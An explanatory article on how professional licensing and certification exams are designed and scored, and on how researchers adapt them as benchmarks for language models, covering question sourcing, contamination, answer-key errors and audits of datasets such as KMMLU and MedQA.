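# Professional Licensing and Qualification Exams as Tests of Language Models

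## What a licensing exam is and what a pass certifies

People take professional licensing and qualification exams to enter an occupation or earn a title within one. Doctors, nurses, lawyers and accountants take them, as do barbers, auctioneers and security guards in many American states. In the 2020s, researchers and companies began giving these exams to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and publishing the scores as evidence of what the models know. The strength of that evidence depends first on what the exam makers want to learn about a person and how they test for it.

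### Licences, certificates and other qualifications

A licence is permission from a government body to work in an occupation, and a licensing exam is one that the law requires a person to pass before practising, such as the NCLEX-RN for registered nurses in the United States. Professional and trade bodies run certification exams, which the law does not require but whose certificates employers and clients value. For example, CFA Institute, a worldwide association of investment professionals, requires candidates for the title of Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) to pass three exams, though many people manage money without the title. American doctors often hold both kinds of credential. A state medical board grants the licence, using results from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and a specialty board may then certify the doctor in a field such as internal medicine.

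The line between licensure and certification is not always clear. Raymond notes in *Job Analysis, Practice Analysis, and the Content of Credentialing Examinations* that state laws often require school teachers to hold certification, which makes the certificate effectively a licence. Some states also license radiologic technologists using a test that began as voluntary.

Other qualification exams support different claims. Some come at the end of a course of study. For example, CFA Institute (2025) says the pass mark (the lowest score that counts as a pass) for its Sustainable Investing Certificate represents basic competence in that one subject. Employers also use selection tests to rank applicants for a limited number of posts. These tests have to distinguish excellent candidates from good ones, while a licensing exam only has to distinguish adequate candidates from inadequate ones.

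*Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025), a book-length chapter on how these exams work, cites estimates that licensing covers more than 1,100 occupations and about 30% of American workers. The official reason for licensing is to protect the public. A patient cannot judge a surgeon beforehand, so the state does some of the judging. But European guilds of the 1200s to 1400s controlled entry to their trades largely to control commerce, and critics accuse licensing boards of the same thing today. The chapter describes a Utah case in which a court let a hair braider work without a licence because the service fell outside the board's interest in protecting the public.

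### From the job to the questions

Exam makers start with a practice analysis, a survey of what members of the profession do. Usually, a group of experts lists the tasks, and a large sample of practitioners rates how important and how frequent each one is. This method is quick and broad, but a list of separate tasks can miss the thinking that connects them. Some analysts therefore build a grid of settings, such as the ward or the emergency department, and competencies, such as medical knowledge or communication, and describe the problems a practitioner has to solve for each combination. Margolis and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis every seven to ten years. American nursing regulators use a three-year cycle, described in NCSBN's *The Life Cycle of the NCLEX Test Plan*.

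From the survey, the exam's makers keep only the parts of the job that bear on public health, safety and welfare and that they can test in the format and hours available. This leaves out a good deal of the job. They turn what remains into a content outline, often called a blueprint, which gives each subject a share of the exam. In the first of the three CFA exams, ethics takes 15–20% and derivatives 5–8%. The 2026 outline for registered nurses gives 13–19% to drugs and infusions and 6–12% to patients' psychological and social needs.

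Practitioners then write the items, which are single questions with their answer options. NBME, the organisation that develops much of the American medical licensing exam, draws on more than 400 physicians, medical school teachers and other health professionals. Its staff train them in question writing, and committees then review each item, sometimes over several rounds (NBME, 2026). CFA Institute uses a similar process, in which more than 100 certified members write items. About three quarters of them are practitioners and the rest are academics. According to CFA Institute's *Where theory meets practice*, every item must also relate to a published learning outcome, and a candidate must be able to answer it from the official curriculum alone. On the first-level exam each item has three options, and the two distractors (the wrong ones) each reproduce a common mistake in calculation or logic.

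Multiple choice has been the most common format since the 1960s because it covers many topics in a short time and machines can mark it. Its weakness is that candidates choose from a list of answers, while their work will require them to produce their own. So some exams also require written answers, such as the essays in the third CFA exam. The exam for American accountants includes simulated tasks in which candidates consult the professional literature.

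Exam makers try out new items by mixing them, unscored and unlabelled, with the items that count. On the Level I CFA exam, 20 of the 180 items are of this kind. The makers then check the item facility (the share of test takers who answered correctly) and whether strong candidates did better on the item than weak ones. Items that do well on both measures are used in later exams, but they can become outdated. When guidelines on hormone replacement therapy changed in the early 2000s, the medical licensing programme had to review its questions on the subject. NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) ends with the item's retirement.

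These statistics come from human candidates, most of whom have had much the same training, so an item rated hard is one that is hard for them. The procedure gives no reason to expect that the same items would be hard for a computer program, or that it would choose the same distractors.

### Setting the pass mark

Licensing bodies set a standard of performance rather than passing a fixed share of candidates, such as the best 60%, because a fixed share would let in weak practitioners in a weak year. The method they use most is named after William Angoff, the American testing specialist who described it in 1971. A panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just competent, and each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each item correctly. The sum of a judge's probabilities is the score that judge expects from the borderline candidate, and the pass mark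 is the average of the judges' sums (Ricker).

With five items and two judges it looks like this:

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Total | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The pass mark is 3.5 out of 5, so a candidate who can only score whole points needs four correct answers. The judges differ by a full point, which is a sign that the mark is uncertain. Luck matters too. If the averages are exactly right and the answers are independent, the borderline candidate scores four or more about 52% of the time. A longer exam would not help that candidate, whose ability is at the pass mark by definition, but it would reduce the number of people near the mark whose results depend on chance.

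The arithmetic of setting a pass mark is simple, but the estimates behind it are hard to make. Judges who qualified long ago tend to forget what a beginner knows and expect too much, while others underestimate how hard candidates study. Established practitioners may also prefer a high pass mark that limits competition, and teachers whose programmes depend on good results may prefer a low one. Most boards therefore use a modified version of the method that adds discussion and data, though the pass mark is still a policy decision. CFA Institute has its panel judge the whole exam three times, the second time after discussing figures for each item and the third after seeing how candidates actually did. The panel produces a range, which the institute's governors consider when choosing the pass mark. The nursing board likewise weighs its panel's advice against past results and a survey of educators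 and employers.

Because candidates sit different versions of an exam, the pass mark also has to carry over from one version to the next. This is done by a statistical adjustment called equating. If a new version is slightly harder, candidates need fewer correct answers to pass. CFA Institute's *Understanding your exam results* compares equating to converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The institute converts the number of correct answers into a scale score, and on the first-level exam, which is scored from 1000 to 1900, the pass mark is always 1600. Equating no longer works when the exam itself changes, so the institute had to set the pass marks again after it shortened its exams and moved them to computers in 2021.

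The nursing exam gives each candidate different items. According to NCSBN's *NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), the computer updates its estimate of the candidate's ability after every answer, then picks an item that the candidate has about an even chance of getting right. In most cases the exam stops once the computer is 95% certain that the candidate is above or below the passing standard. Strong and weak candidates can both answer about half their items correctly, because the strong ones get harder items. The percentage of correct answers is therefore almost useless for telling who passed.

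### Minimum competence, and the rest of the requirements

A pass certifies to the public that the candidate has met a minimum standard. For nurses, that standard is the minimum ability needed for safe and effective entry-level practice. Buckendahl (2023), in *Evaluating Licensure Exams*, a set of slides for a California licensing board, compares the exam to a driving test and describes it as "not a predictor of success". Boards also do not design the scores to rank the people who pass, and nurses receive the same licence whether they pass narrowly or easily.

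Margolis and colleagues object to the common phrase "entry level" because it suggests a licence for simple cases, with the rest to come later. A state that licenses a doctor does not restrict the doctor to easy patients, just as a new driver may legally drive in heavy traffic. On this view, the minimum standard applies to the whole field from the first day. Certification bodies have reason to describe a higher standard in their publicity than the one they design their exams around. CFA Institute's digital badge describes the holder's competency as "superior", while the institute's account of its exams defines the underlying body of knowledge by what "basic competence" requires.

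The exam is also only one requirement. Most credentials require education and supervised experience too, and American bar authorities look into an applicant's character. The CFA title requires all three exams, at least 4,000 hours of relevant work over at least 36 months, two or three professional references and membership of the institute. Each requirement makes up for gaps in the others. Teachers at professional schools often argue that a degree from an accredited programme should be enough. Defenders of exams answer that schools depend on tuition fees and so have reasons to keep weak students, which is why somebody independent should check. The exam tests knowledge and judgment, but it can leave out most of professional conduct, communication and the ability to work within an organisation because other people have watched the candidate deal with clients and colleagues. A language model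 that passes has met only one of the requirements, and the exam's makers assumed that candidates would have to meet the others too.

### Validity

Testing specialists use the term validity for whether a score supports a conclusion, and they traditionally distinguish three kinds. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) defines them with language models in mind, and the definitions also apply easily to licensing exams.

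An exam has content validity when its items represent the knowledge and tasks it is meant to cover. Test developers use a practice analysis and a content outline to achieve this. A nursing exam with nothing on infection control would lack content validity, even if each of its items worked well.

Criterion validity is agreement with an outside measure, such as how well people later do the job. For licensing exams, the ideal evidence would show that people who pass practise competently and people who fail do not, but it can't be collected because those who fail never get to practise. Certification exams don't have this problem because uncertified people can work too. Doctors with higher certification scores face disciplinary action less often.

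Construct validity is the extent to which differences in score come from differences in the ability the test is supposed to measure, rather than from factors such as reading speed or a leaked question paper. Margolis and colleagues describe an experiment that randomly assigned physicians to answer clinical questions under time limits, with or without an electronic reference work. Access to the reference work did not change what the test measured. The researchers suspected that removing the time limit would change it a great deal, because the test would then measure skill at looking things up, and somebody with no medical training might pass.

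Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity to psychology in 1955, and Samuel Messick later argued that it includes the other two kinds, content and criterion validity. All three held that researchers validate an interpretation of an exam score rather than the exam itself. The same result on the same exam can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. A New York court case, *Gulino v. Board of Education*, depended on this distinction. The state's teacher licensing exam was meant to show minimum competence, but teachers who failed it lost promotions and full-time posts, so the court treated it as an employment test, which legally requires different evidence.

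Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, turned the idea into a procedure that breaks the path from answers to decision into four inferences. Scoring converts a candidate's answers into a mark. Generalisation goes from that mark to the one the candidate would get on all the items that might have appeared. Extrapolation goes from there to performance in real work, and the last inference leads to a decision, such as granting a licence. The argument is only as strong as its weakest inference. Exam bodies have good evidence for the first two, thanks to standardised conditions and careful sampling, but much less for extrapolation, because real work depends on so much besides knowledge. For human candidates, years of training and supervised practice help to support extrapolation. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for language models.

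### How language models came to sit these exams

Machine learning researchers already measured progress on shared question sets, and professional exams supplied questions with agreed answers. Alaa and colleagues also blame the tendency to think of language models as people, which made human exams look like the natural test. The practice became the norm in medicine, where 60 of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years tested them on public question sets built from medical exams. Results in other fields reached a wider public, especially when OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. In Bloomberg Government's *CFA, CPA Exams Prove Valuable Skills* (2025), accounting professor Jack Castonguay describes how models went in a few years from failing simulated bar and accountancy exams to passing them comfortably, and then to passing all three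 CFA exams in minutes. He writes that members of these professions may have reason to fear near-term job losses if the exams certify technical proficiency, but that a pass by a language model is about what one should expect if the exams certify minimum competence and much of what they test is rules and formulas.

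## Choosing an exam to test a language model

Researchers who want to know how well a language model understands tax law or nursing need questions, correct answers and some idea of what a good score is. They can pay specialists to write new questions, as the makers of some of the hardest benchmarks (question sets for comparing models) did. But Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, point out that such sets cost so much to write that their makers struggle to update them. Their own benchmark uses 14 South Korean licensing exams, whose papers the government publishes every year.

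### What a ready-made exam provides

A professional exam already has most of what a test of a language model needs. Practitioners have written and reviewed the questions, and there is usually an official answer key. The exam also has a pass mark, which gives a score some meaning beyond a comparison with other models. Most of the Korean exams require 60% overall and at least 40% in every subject, and Hong and colleagues could apply the same rule to models.

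New editions matter because older ones may be contaminated, meaning that their questions or answers are in a model's training data. Once an exam paper is on the internet, a high score on it may come from memory. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), a test of Japanese financial knowledge, used only exam papers from May to August 2026, later than the reported training cutoff of every model tested. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, helped convert the papers into a usable form. One author then compared all 321 questions with the originals, which took about two hours for each of the six exams.

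Human results are the least dependable advantage of licensing exams. Taiwan's Ministry of Examination publishes only a composite score for each profession's multiple-choice exams, which include subjects such as English. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *TW-LegalBench*, therefore had no human scores for their 16,493 legal questions alone. They estimated from the admission cutoffs that a successful candidate would need about 70–80%. They could get candidates' scores for the bar exam's essays.

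### Local law and practice

A national exam tests knowledge of one country's rules, which general benchmarks mostly don't cover. Many of those benchmarks were first written in English and rely on American material, so their law questions often still test American law after being translated into Korean.

Hong and colleagues tested four models on Korean translations of a popular American benchmark and on the Korean licensing exams. The two sets of scores were close in medicine and much further apart in law. The Korean legal exams may be harder than the translated questions, which could explain some of the gap. Still, a model's score on the translated law questions was a poor guide to its score on a Korean legal exam.

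Legal reasoning also varies. Chen and colleagues explain that American questions often ask the candidate to compare a situation with earlier cases, while a Taiwanese judge applies the text of a statute directly. Small changes in wording therefore matter, and a model may have learned an old version of the law. Sugiura and colleagues put the date of the applicable law in every prompt because the right answer to a tax question can change from year to year.

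Exams can also be specific to a region within a country. *BhashaBench V1* (2025), an Indian benchmark covering agriculture, law, finance and traditional medicine, includes state exams because they cover regional topics that national exams often leave out.

Whether local content is an advantage depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure medical knowledge that applies anywhere, so they left subjects such as pharmaceutical regulation out of *EMPEC*, their benchmark of Taiwanese exams for health workers. Somebody choosing a model to advise pharmacists in Taiwan would want those questions included.

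### Licence or certificate, one profession or many

A licensing exam is backed by the state and covers work in which mistakes can do serious harm. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), for example, tests models on the exam for American nuclear reactor operators. But many skilled occupations have no licence, and for those a certification exam may be the only recognised standard.

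In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) chose the certificates of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board. The certificates are known worldwide and cover a wide range of the field, and the board publishes its syllabus, sample papers, answers and rules. Two of the 60 models that answered the 1,171 questions reached the 65% pass mark on all 30 sample exams.

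Some benchmarks mix the two kinds of exam. *FIRE* (2026) takes about 14,000 questions from 14 finance qualifications, including the voluntary CFA and the Chinese qualification for securities staff. Mixing gives broad coverage but makes the average hard to interpret. JFinBench gives its six exams equal weight, so a bookkeeping test taken mainly by high school students counts as much as the national licensing exam for tax accountants. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% overall and 98.0% on the bookkeeping test, but 79.4% on the tax accountants' exam, which is the score a tax firm would care about.

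Medicine shows what researchers lose by testing only one profession. Most earlier medical benchmarks used questions for physicians, who are a small part of the health workforce. Luo and colleagues collected 157,803 multiple-choice questions from exams for 20 professions, including nurses, audiologists and dental technicians, and set aside 8,000 of them for testing. GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, averaged 75%, where guessing would give about 25%. The average concealed large differences:

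| Profession | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 90% | 72% |
| Nurse | 83% | 78% |
| Pharmacist | 76% | 60% |
| Dental technician | 59% | 59% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine practitioner | 50% | 63% |

Luo and colleagues suspect that the models did worse where the internet contains less text about the profession. The results for Qwen, a Chinese model, fit that explanation, since it trailed GPT-4 on average but beat it by 13 points on traditional Chinese medicine. Testing the models only on the physicians' exam would have missed the gaps between professions. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have closed the gaps.

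A broad test also has fewer questions for each profession. All the scores for public health specialists in EMPEC are multiples of one seventeenth, which implies that the test set has only 17 questions for them. One more correct answer would raise a model's score by almost six percentage points.

### Past papers, practice papers and question dumps

The best source is a real past paper with the examiners' own answer key. Ukraine's commission for selecting judges publishes its whole question bank for appeal court candidates, with the answers. According to *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Ukrainian copyright law does not protect official documents of this kind, so researchers can share the questions freely. For its multiple-choice exams, *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian legal exams, used only years for which the authorities had released both the paper and the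 key.

Many certification bodies keep their exams secret because they reuse the questions, but researchers can use official sample exams instead. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, wanted to know whether models could support people who work in privacy and AI governance. They bought four sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose certificates are widely regarded as the standard in the field. The exams cover American privacy law, privacy programme management, privacy technology and AI governance. The researchers dropped one question that did not fit the format and gave the remaining 369 to ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92.1% and GPT-5 averaged 91.3%, while the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, averaged 65.3%.

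The association does not publish how it converts correct answers into a scaled score, on which 300 out of 500 is a pass. Witherspoon and colleagues relied on an exam preparation website's estimate and treated about 83% correct as a certain pass. The best models scored well above that, but whether the weaker ones passed depends on the estimate. The paper's conclusion also overstates DeepSeek-R1's results, listing it as above 90% on all four exams when it scored 86.7% on American privacy law. The models did worst on that exam's state law section, averaging 66%, compared with 95% on workplace privacy.

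Unofficial practice tests are easier to find and cover almost every occupation. *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset: The First 500 Jobs for Large Language Models* (Noever and Ciolino, 2023) used them for the widest survey of its time, which covered 1,149 certifications. Of these, 1,100 came from online practice tests and the other 49 were synthetic. GPT-3 passed 39% of the 1,149 by answering more than 70% of the questions correctly. The abstract presents the survey as a way to evaluate "employable skills".

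The 1,100 practice tests were weak evidence because they had only 5,197 questions in total, or about five each. On a five-question test, a model needs at least four correct answers to score more than 70%. A model that can answer only 60% of the questions in a field would do this about a third of the time. Many of the passes and failures may therefore have been due to chance.

Some of the tests also left out the skill they were meant to certify. GPT-3.5 passed written tests for wine and beer tasters, and it scored 100% on questions for a certificate in offensive hacking, though the real hacking exam requires candidates to break into computers. Noever and Ciolino acknowledged that multiple choice might not suit every subject and called for more tests based on experience. *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing* (2023) later reused the collection and added more than 40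 multiple-choice tests for pilots and aircraft mechanics.

The least official source is a question dump, a website where users share questions from certification exams. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) took 437 questions from such sites to compare general knowledge of computer security with specialised knowledge. The set has 200 questions on Cisco networks, 141 on configuring the products of the security company Fortinet, 43 on the security of industrial control systems and 53 on ISA/IEC 62443, a technical standard for securing those systems. The researchers checked each question by hand and corrected or removed doubtful ones.

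The study used 80%, which is typical for such certificates, as the pass mark for a human professional. The best models reached it on the Cisco questions. No model got above 62.4% on the Fortinet product questions, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on the questions about the industrial standard, with 81%. That test had 53 questions, so the model got 43 right and would have failed with 42. The Fortinet result is less sensitive to a single answer because every model was far below the pass mark, although the newest models tested were from 2025.

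Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that their source may have skewed the sample, because people tend to post questions they found hard or surprising, and practical configuration tasks rarely appear. They did not publish the full questions, to avoid infringing intellectual property, so outsiders must request access to check the answers.

### Multiple choice, written answers and images

Most of these benchmarks are entirely multiple choice, so a model's answers are as easy to mark as a person's. Professions that require constructed responses, which are written answers such as essays or calculations, usually do so to test skills other than those tested by multiple choice. In Japan, the multiple-choice part of the bar exam tests legal knowledge and reasoning, while the essays test whether a candidate can analyse a problem, organise the material and argue a case. *JBE-QA* (2025) uses only the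 multiple-choice part.

Requiring written answers can change the result. Chen and colleagues included 117 essay questions from the Taiwanese exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors. The best models did well enough to pass the lawyers' exam, which 11% of candidates pass, but not the exams for judges or prosecutors, which 1–2% pass. In JFinBench, the leading models had the most room to improve on the tax accountants' exam, which consists entirely of essays and long calculations. Its subject matter may also be harder, so the format may not be the only reason.

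Written answers are difficult to mark. The Thai bar exam has ten essay questions in each session, and examiners score each answer from 0 to 10. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) notes that the examiners do not practise marking to a common standard before each session, so a benchmark that relies on one examiner's marks reflects that examiner's habits. Researchers can instead use a model judge, a language model that marks the answers, as Chen et al. and Sugiura et al. did. But *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, concludes from earlier work on bar exams that human markers remain indispensable.

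Many researchers leave out questions that are awkward to test. Ul Haq and Cabot dropped the essay questions from the expert-level software testing exams, so the two models that passed every exam had passed only the multiple-choice part at that level. Luo and colleagues removed questions that depend on images or tables, and Keppler and colleagues removed those that depend on images. Ul Haq and Cabot, however, kept 31 questions with images, and JFinBench has 12, including some with diagrams of plots of land.

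Removing part of an exam weakens the comparison with the pass mark. The exam body sets that mark for the whole exam, and a model tested without the X-ray or essay questions has taken a different exam. A researcher who wants to report a pass, rather than just a percentage, has good reason to prefer an exam that the model can take in full.

### The case against exams, and the case for a first filter

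Critics argue that exam-based tests favour what is easy to mark. Researchers tend to choose multiple-choice exams, which has produced a lot of evidence about how well models answer short questions. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a survey of more than 200 benchmarks, call the evaluation of professional skill "exam-oriented" and say that scores no longer reflect how useful models are. Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about law, where lawyers must work from a client's particular facts without a list of possible answers.

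*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorts public benchmarks by the 41 general work activities in the American government's occupational database. Seventeen of the activities, all physical or managerial, have no benchmark, and some of the other 24 have only a few. "Developing Objectives and Strategies", for example, has two, one of which is the bar exam.

The alternative is to give models whole pieces of work. *JobBench* (2026) has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, each with a scenario, the documents the worker would need and a list of yes-or-no checks on the result. These tasks are much closer to a job, but somebody has to invent each one, collect the files (502 in all) and write the checks.

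Exams are much cheaper than trials with real files, which is the main argument for using them first. Running Claude Fable 5 once through JFinBench at its highest setting costs about $180, at an average of $0.555 per question, and the cheapest model costs about $2. Hong and colleagues argue that anyone deploying a model as a legal assistant should first make sure it meets the standard for professional certification. On this view an exam is a filter, and only a model that knows the rules of inheritance tax, for example, should go on to a trial with real files.

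Exams can still filter out weaker models, but they separate the top models less well. In JFinBench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored above 93%, while the ten others ranged from 89% down to 51%. The main test allowed no reference material, but tax accountants can look things up at work, so the test may reject a model that would be good enough with access to the statute. When Sugiura and colleagues gave the models a terminal and web access, the gap between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) shrank from 12 points to about 4.

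## Collecting the questions and checking the answers

Exam boards review their questions, but errors can enter when researchers copy them later. A website can drop a diagram or lose the raised 2 in m², text-recognition software can misread a table, and machine translation can add typos and unnatural phrasing. Answers can also become outdated when laws or medical guidelines change. A test built from a well-made exam can therefore contain hundreds of faulty questions. These problems are well documented in South Korea, where researchers collected exam questions from websites, later audited them, and then built a new set from the government's own exam papers.

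### Errors in KMMLU

Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *KMMLU* to test expert knowledge in Korean without relying on translated American questions. Their program collected 371,002 questions from 533 sources, mostly licensing exams. They then filtered out duplicates, badly copied questions and anything doubtful, even if that meant losing some good questions, which left 243,777. For the test set they took 35,030 questions on which human candidates had done worst. This may have favoured faulty questions, since candidates can also do badly on a question because its answer key is wrong or a table is missing.

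To find errors, Son and colleagues released the dataset for six months, received five reports from users and changed 741 questions. They then reviewed the whole test set by hand for copyrighted material, replaced 147 questions and reported finding no other errors.

Hong and colleagues, whose co-authors include Guijin Son, the first author of the original paper, audited the test set again in 2025 and found faults in 2,684 questions, or 7.66%:

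| Fault | Questions | Share of test set | Effect on models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor clarity (unclear or ungrammatical text) | 1,284 | 3.67% | Lower |
| Notation error in mathematics or chemistry | 846 | 2.42% | Lower |
| Ill-posed (a table, figure or other reference is missing) | 512 | 1.46% | Lower |
| Leaked answer (the question text contains the answer) | 42 | 0.11% | Higher |

Leaked answers made the models look better than they were, but they affected only 42 questions and can add only about a tenth of a point to a score on the whole test. The other three faults affect about 7.5% of the questions. If a model did 20 points worse on those than on the rest, its total would fall by about 1.5 points.

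The 7.66% figure is an estimate. Hong and colleagues found the leaked answers by searching for overlapping text, but used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to flag the rest. They instructed it to check whether each question lacked a reference and whether its notation and grammar were correct. One example of bad grammar was a Korean sentence with a space after every syllable. The instructions did not include checking the answer key, and none of the four categories covers a wrong key, so the audit gives no estimate of how many keys are wrong.

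Hong and colleagues also found that 5.36% of the test set consisted of duplicates, because related exams share questions, and that 5.46% overlapped with KMMLU's training set. A duplicate gives one question double weight and makes the test smaller than it appears. The overlap matters more, because training a model on the published training questions may also teach it some of the test answers.

### Cleaning the old set and building a new one

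Hong and colleagues made two replacements for the old benchmark. One, KMMLU-Redux, is a cleaned subset of it, drawn from 100 technical qualification exams that require a bachelor's degree or at least nine years of industry experience. The researchers used only the latest sitting of each exam to avoid outdated answers. They then gave the questions to seven small language models and dropped every question that four or more of them answered correctly, which removed 38.6%. They reviewed the rest by hand and removed duplicates and questions that also appeared in a large public collection of web text, which left 2,587 questions.

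Filtering out easy questions makes the manual review more important. A model that knows the subject will usually be marked wrong on a question whose answer key is wrong, so the filter tends to keep such questions. If 3% of the keys were wrong at the start and the filter removed none of those questions, almost 5% would be wrong afterwards.

Models scored lower on Redux than on KMMLU, as the researchers intended, but their order hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.995, where 1 means an identical order. The larger models in the study scored between 33% and 81% on Redux, and when scores are spread that widely, a few points of error rarely change the order. A test with that much error can therefore rank a varied group of models well and still put one of them on the wrong side of a pass mark.

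The second replacement, KMMLU-Pro, is the set of 14 licensing exams mentioned earlier, including those for physicians, patent attorneys and customs brokers. It has 2,822 questions. Hong and colleagues downloaded the exam papers from government websites as PDF files and used GPT-4o to turn the pages into text. GPT-4o had trouble with tables and blurred pages, so 23 annotators compared its output with the originals. They corrected errors, rebuilt tables and described images in words. They dropped questions whose images they could not describe, and those for which the examiners had accepted more than one answer.

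The annotators were graduates but not members of the professions concerned. The work took eight working days and cost about $14,000, or roughly $5 per question. Hong and colleagues argue that official exam papers guarantee correct answers, so nobody with a licence had to check the answer key. Using official papers does avoid errors introduced by websites, but not mistakes made by the board itself or answers outdated by changes in the law since the exam. Hong and colleagues reduce the risk of outdated answers by promising a new edition every year.

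The 823 questions for lawyers, physicians, dentists and pharmacists are an exception to the official-source rule. They come from two earlier research datasets, so their quality depends partly on other people's checks.

Describing images in words can also make a question easier. If an annotator writes that an X-ray shows a shadow on the left lung, the annotator has done part of the candidate's work.

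### Checks for a new dataset

It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, because each one leaves fewer questions for an expert to read. The first is to find the official exam paper and its final answer key. This can be hard, because a dataset may sound official when its questions come from elsewhere. MedQA, the best-known medical benchmark, has 1,273 test questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, but its makers collected them from public websites. *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) traces questions to three exam-preparation question banks: Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio.

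A reviewer should compare each answer with the law or guideline in force when the model takes the test, unless the prompt gives the date of the applicable law, as it does in JFinBench. For *MediQAl*, a French medical question set, an expert reviewed 150 questions that had already passed automatic filters. Seven had answers that were right when the exam took place but wrong under current recommendations.

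The third check is for questions that the board has annulled or changed since the exam. Boards and question banks keep correcting their questions after datasets have copied them. Liu and colleagues found 12 MedQA questions that the source websites had since rewritten to remove an ambiguity. One, which MedQA still has in its old form, describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur and asks for the likely cause. The newer version adds that the infant has tetany, a muscle spasm, which points to a missing piece of chromosome 22 rather than to the mother's drinking.

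Liu and colleagues found 14 MedQA questions that were missing a figure the candidate needed. One refers to a graph of pressure and volume in the heart, so a search for words such as "shown" would find it. Another describes a woman with heartburn, hand pain and a cough but never mentions a picture, so only a comparison with the original question reveals that it came with a chest scan showing scarred lungs.

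OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini answered the 26 ambiguous or incomplete questions without pointing out a problem in any of them. GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, flagged six of them.

After these checks, a qualified practitioner should read the remaining questions. Anyone with the right training can catch some errors. For example, the medical students who reviewed questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed one whose answer key named the wrong cranial nerve for chewing. But some errors need a specialist. The MediQAl expert judged 124 of the 150 questions correct, nine wrong, seven outdated and four too short of clinical detail to answer, but could not assess the other six because they were outside the expert's field.

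*Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, a study of Spain's official exam for specialist training, shows how to organise a review of exam questions. Five doctors from different specialties checked all the questions from 2009 to 2013, 235 a year, for flaws in how they were written. They first reviewed a batch together to agree on criteria, then divided the questions by specialty. They needed outside help with fewer than 1% of the questions.

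Having experts review every question is expensive, so some projects, such as *MediQAl*, check only a sample. Others use a language model to find suspicious questions and leave the decision to doctors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) did this for MedCalc-Bench, a test of clinical calculations whose answers came from GPT-4 and hand-written code rather than an exam board. GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one case, and the code counted part of a coma score twice in another. The audit concluded that at least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate, and that the original answers understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

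Screening by model can miss errors in the answer key. Doctors see only the questions that the model flags, and a model that makes the same mistake as the key is unlikely to flag it. Newer models may share fewer of these mistakes. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and noticed that some of the new ones could correct poor reference answers.

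The reviewers' judgments also need checking, because experts disagree. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), a paper on Google's medical models, reports the largest review of MedQA's answer key. At least three American physicians answered each test question, judged the official answer and noted any missing information. The researchers then simulated committees of three physicians. Counting only unanimous votes, they found that 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% probably had a wrong key and 0.7% were ambiguous, or about 7% in total. Agreement was lowest on wrong keys, at 87.6%. When a majority was enough, the share of questions judged bad rose to as much as 20.9%.

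Disagreement also grows on hard questions. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) gave clinicians 319 MedQA questions, most of which an earlier GPT-4 model had got wrong. Individual clinicians' agreement with the answer key ranged from 50.7% to 58.8%. On 97 questions, neither of the first two clinicians chose the official answer. The key may have been wrong, the question may have been hard, or the clinicians may have followed British practice where the key assumed American practice. The clinicians had also read the model's answer, which was usually wrong according to the key and could have swayed them.

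Reviewers cannot settle cases like these by voting. They should come from the country where the exam is given, choose an answer before they see the key, and cite a guideline or statute when they reject the official answer. If the answer is still disputed, the researcher can publish the score with and without the question.

### How many benchmark makers check

Many published benchmarks show no sign of such checks. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, rated 56 medical benchmarks on 46 criteria, 11 of them about the data. A language model gave each benchmark provisional scores, and three researchers with clinical computing experience corrected the scores.

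| Weakness | Benchmarks (of 56) |
|---|---|
| Did not address contamination | 49 (88%) |
| No clear plan for maintenance | 45 (80%) |
| Data not diverse or representative enough | 37 (66%) |
| No public channel for feedback | 35 (63%) |
| No clear data audit or expert review | 31 (55%) |

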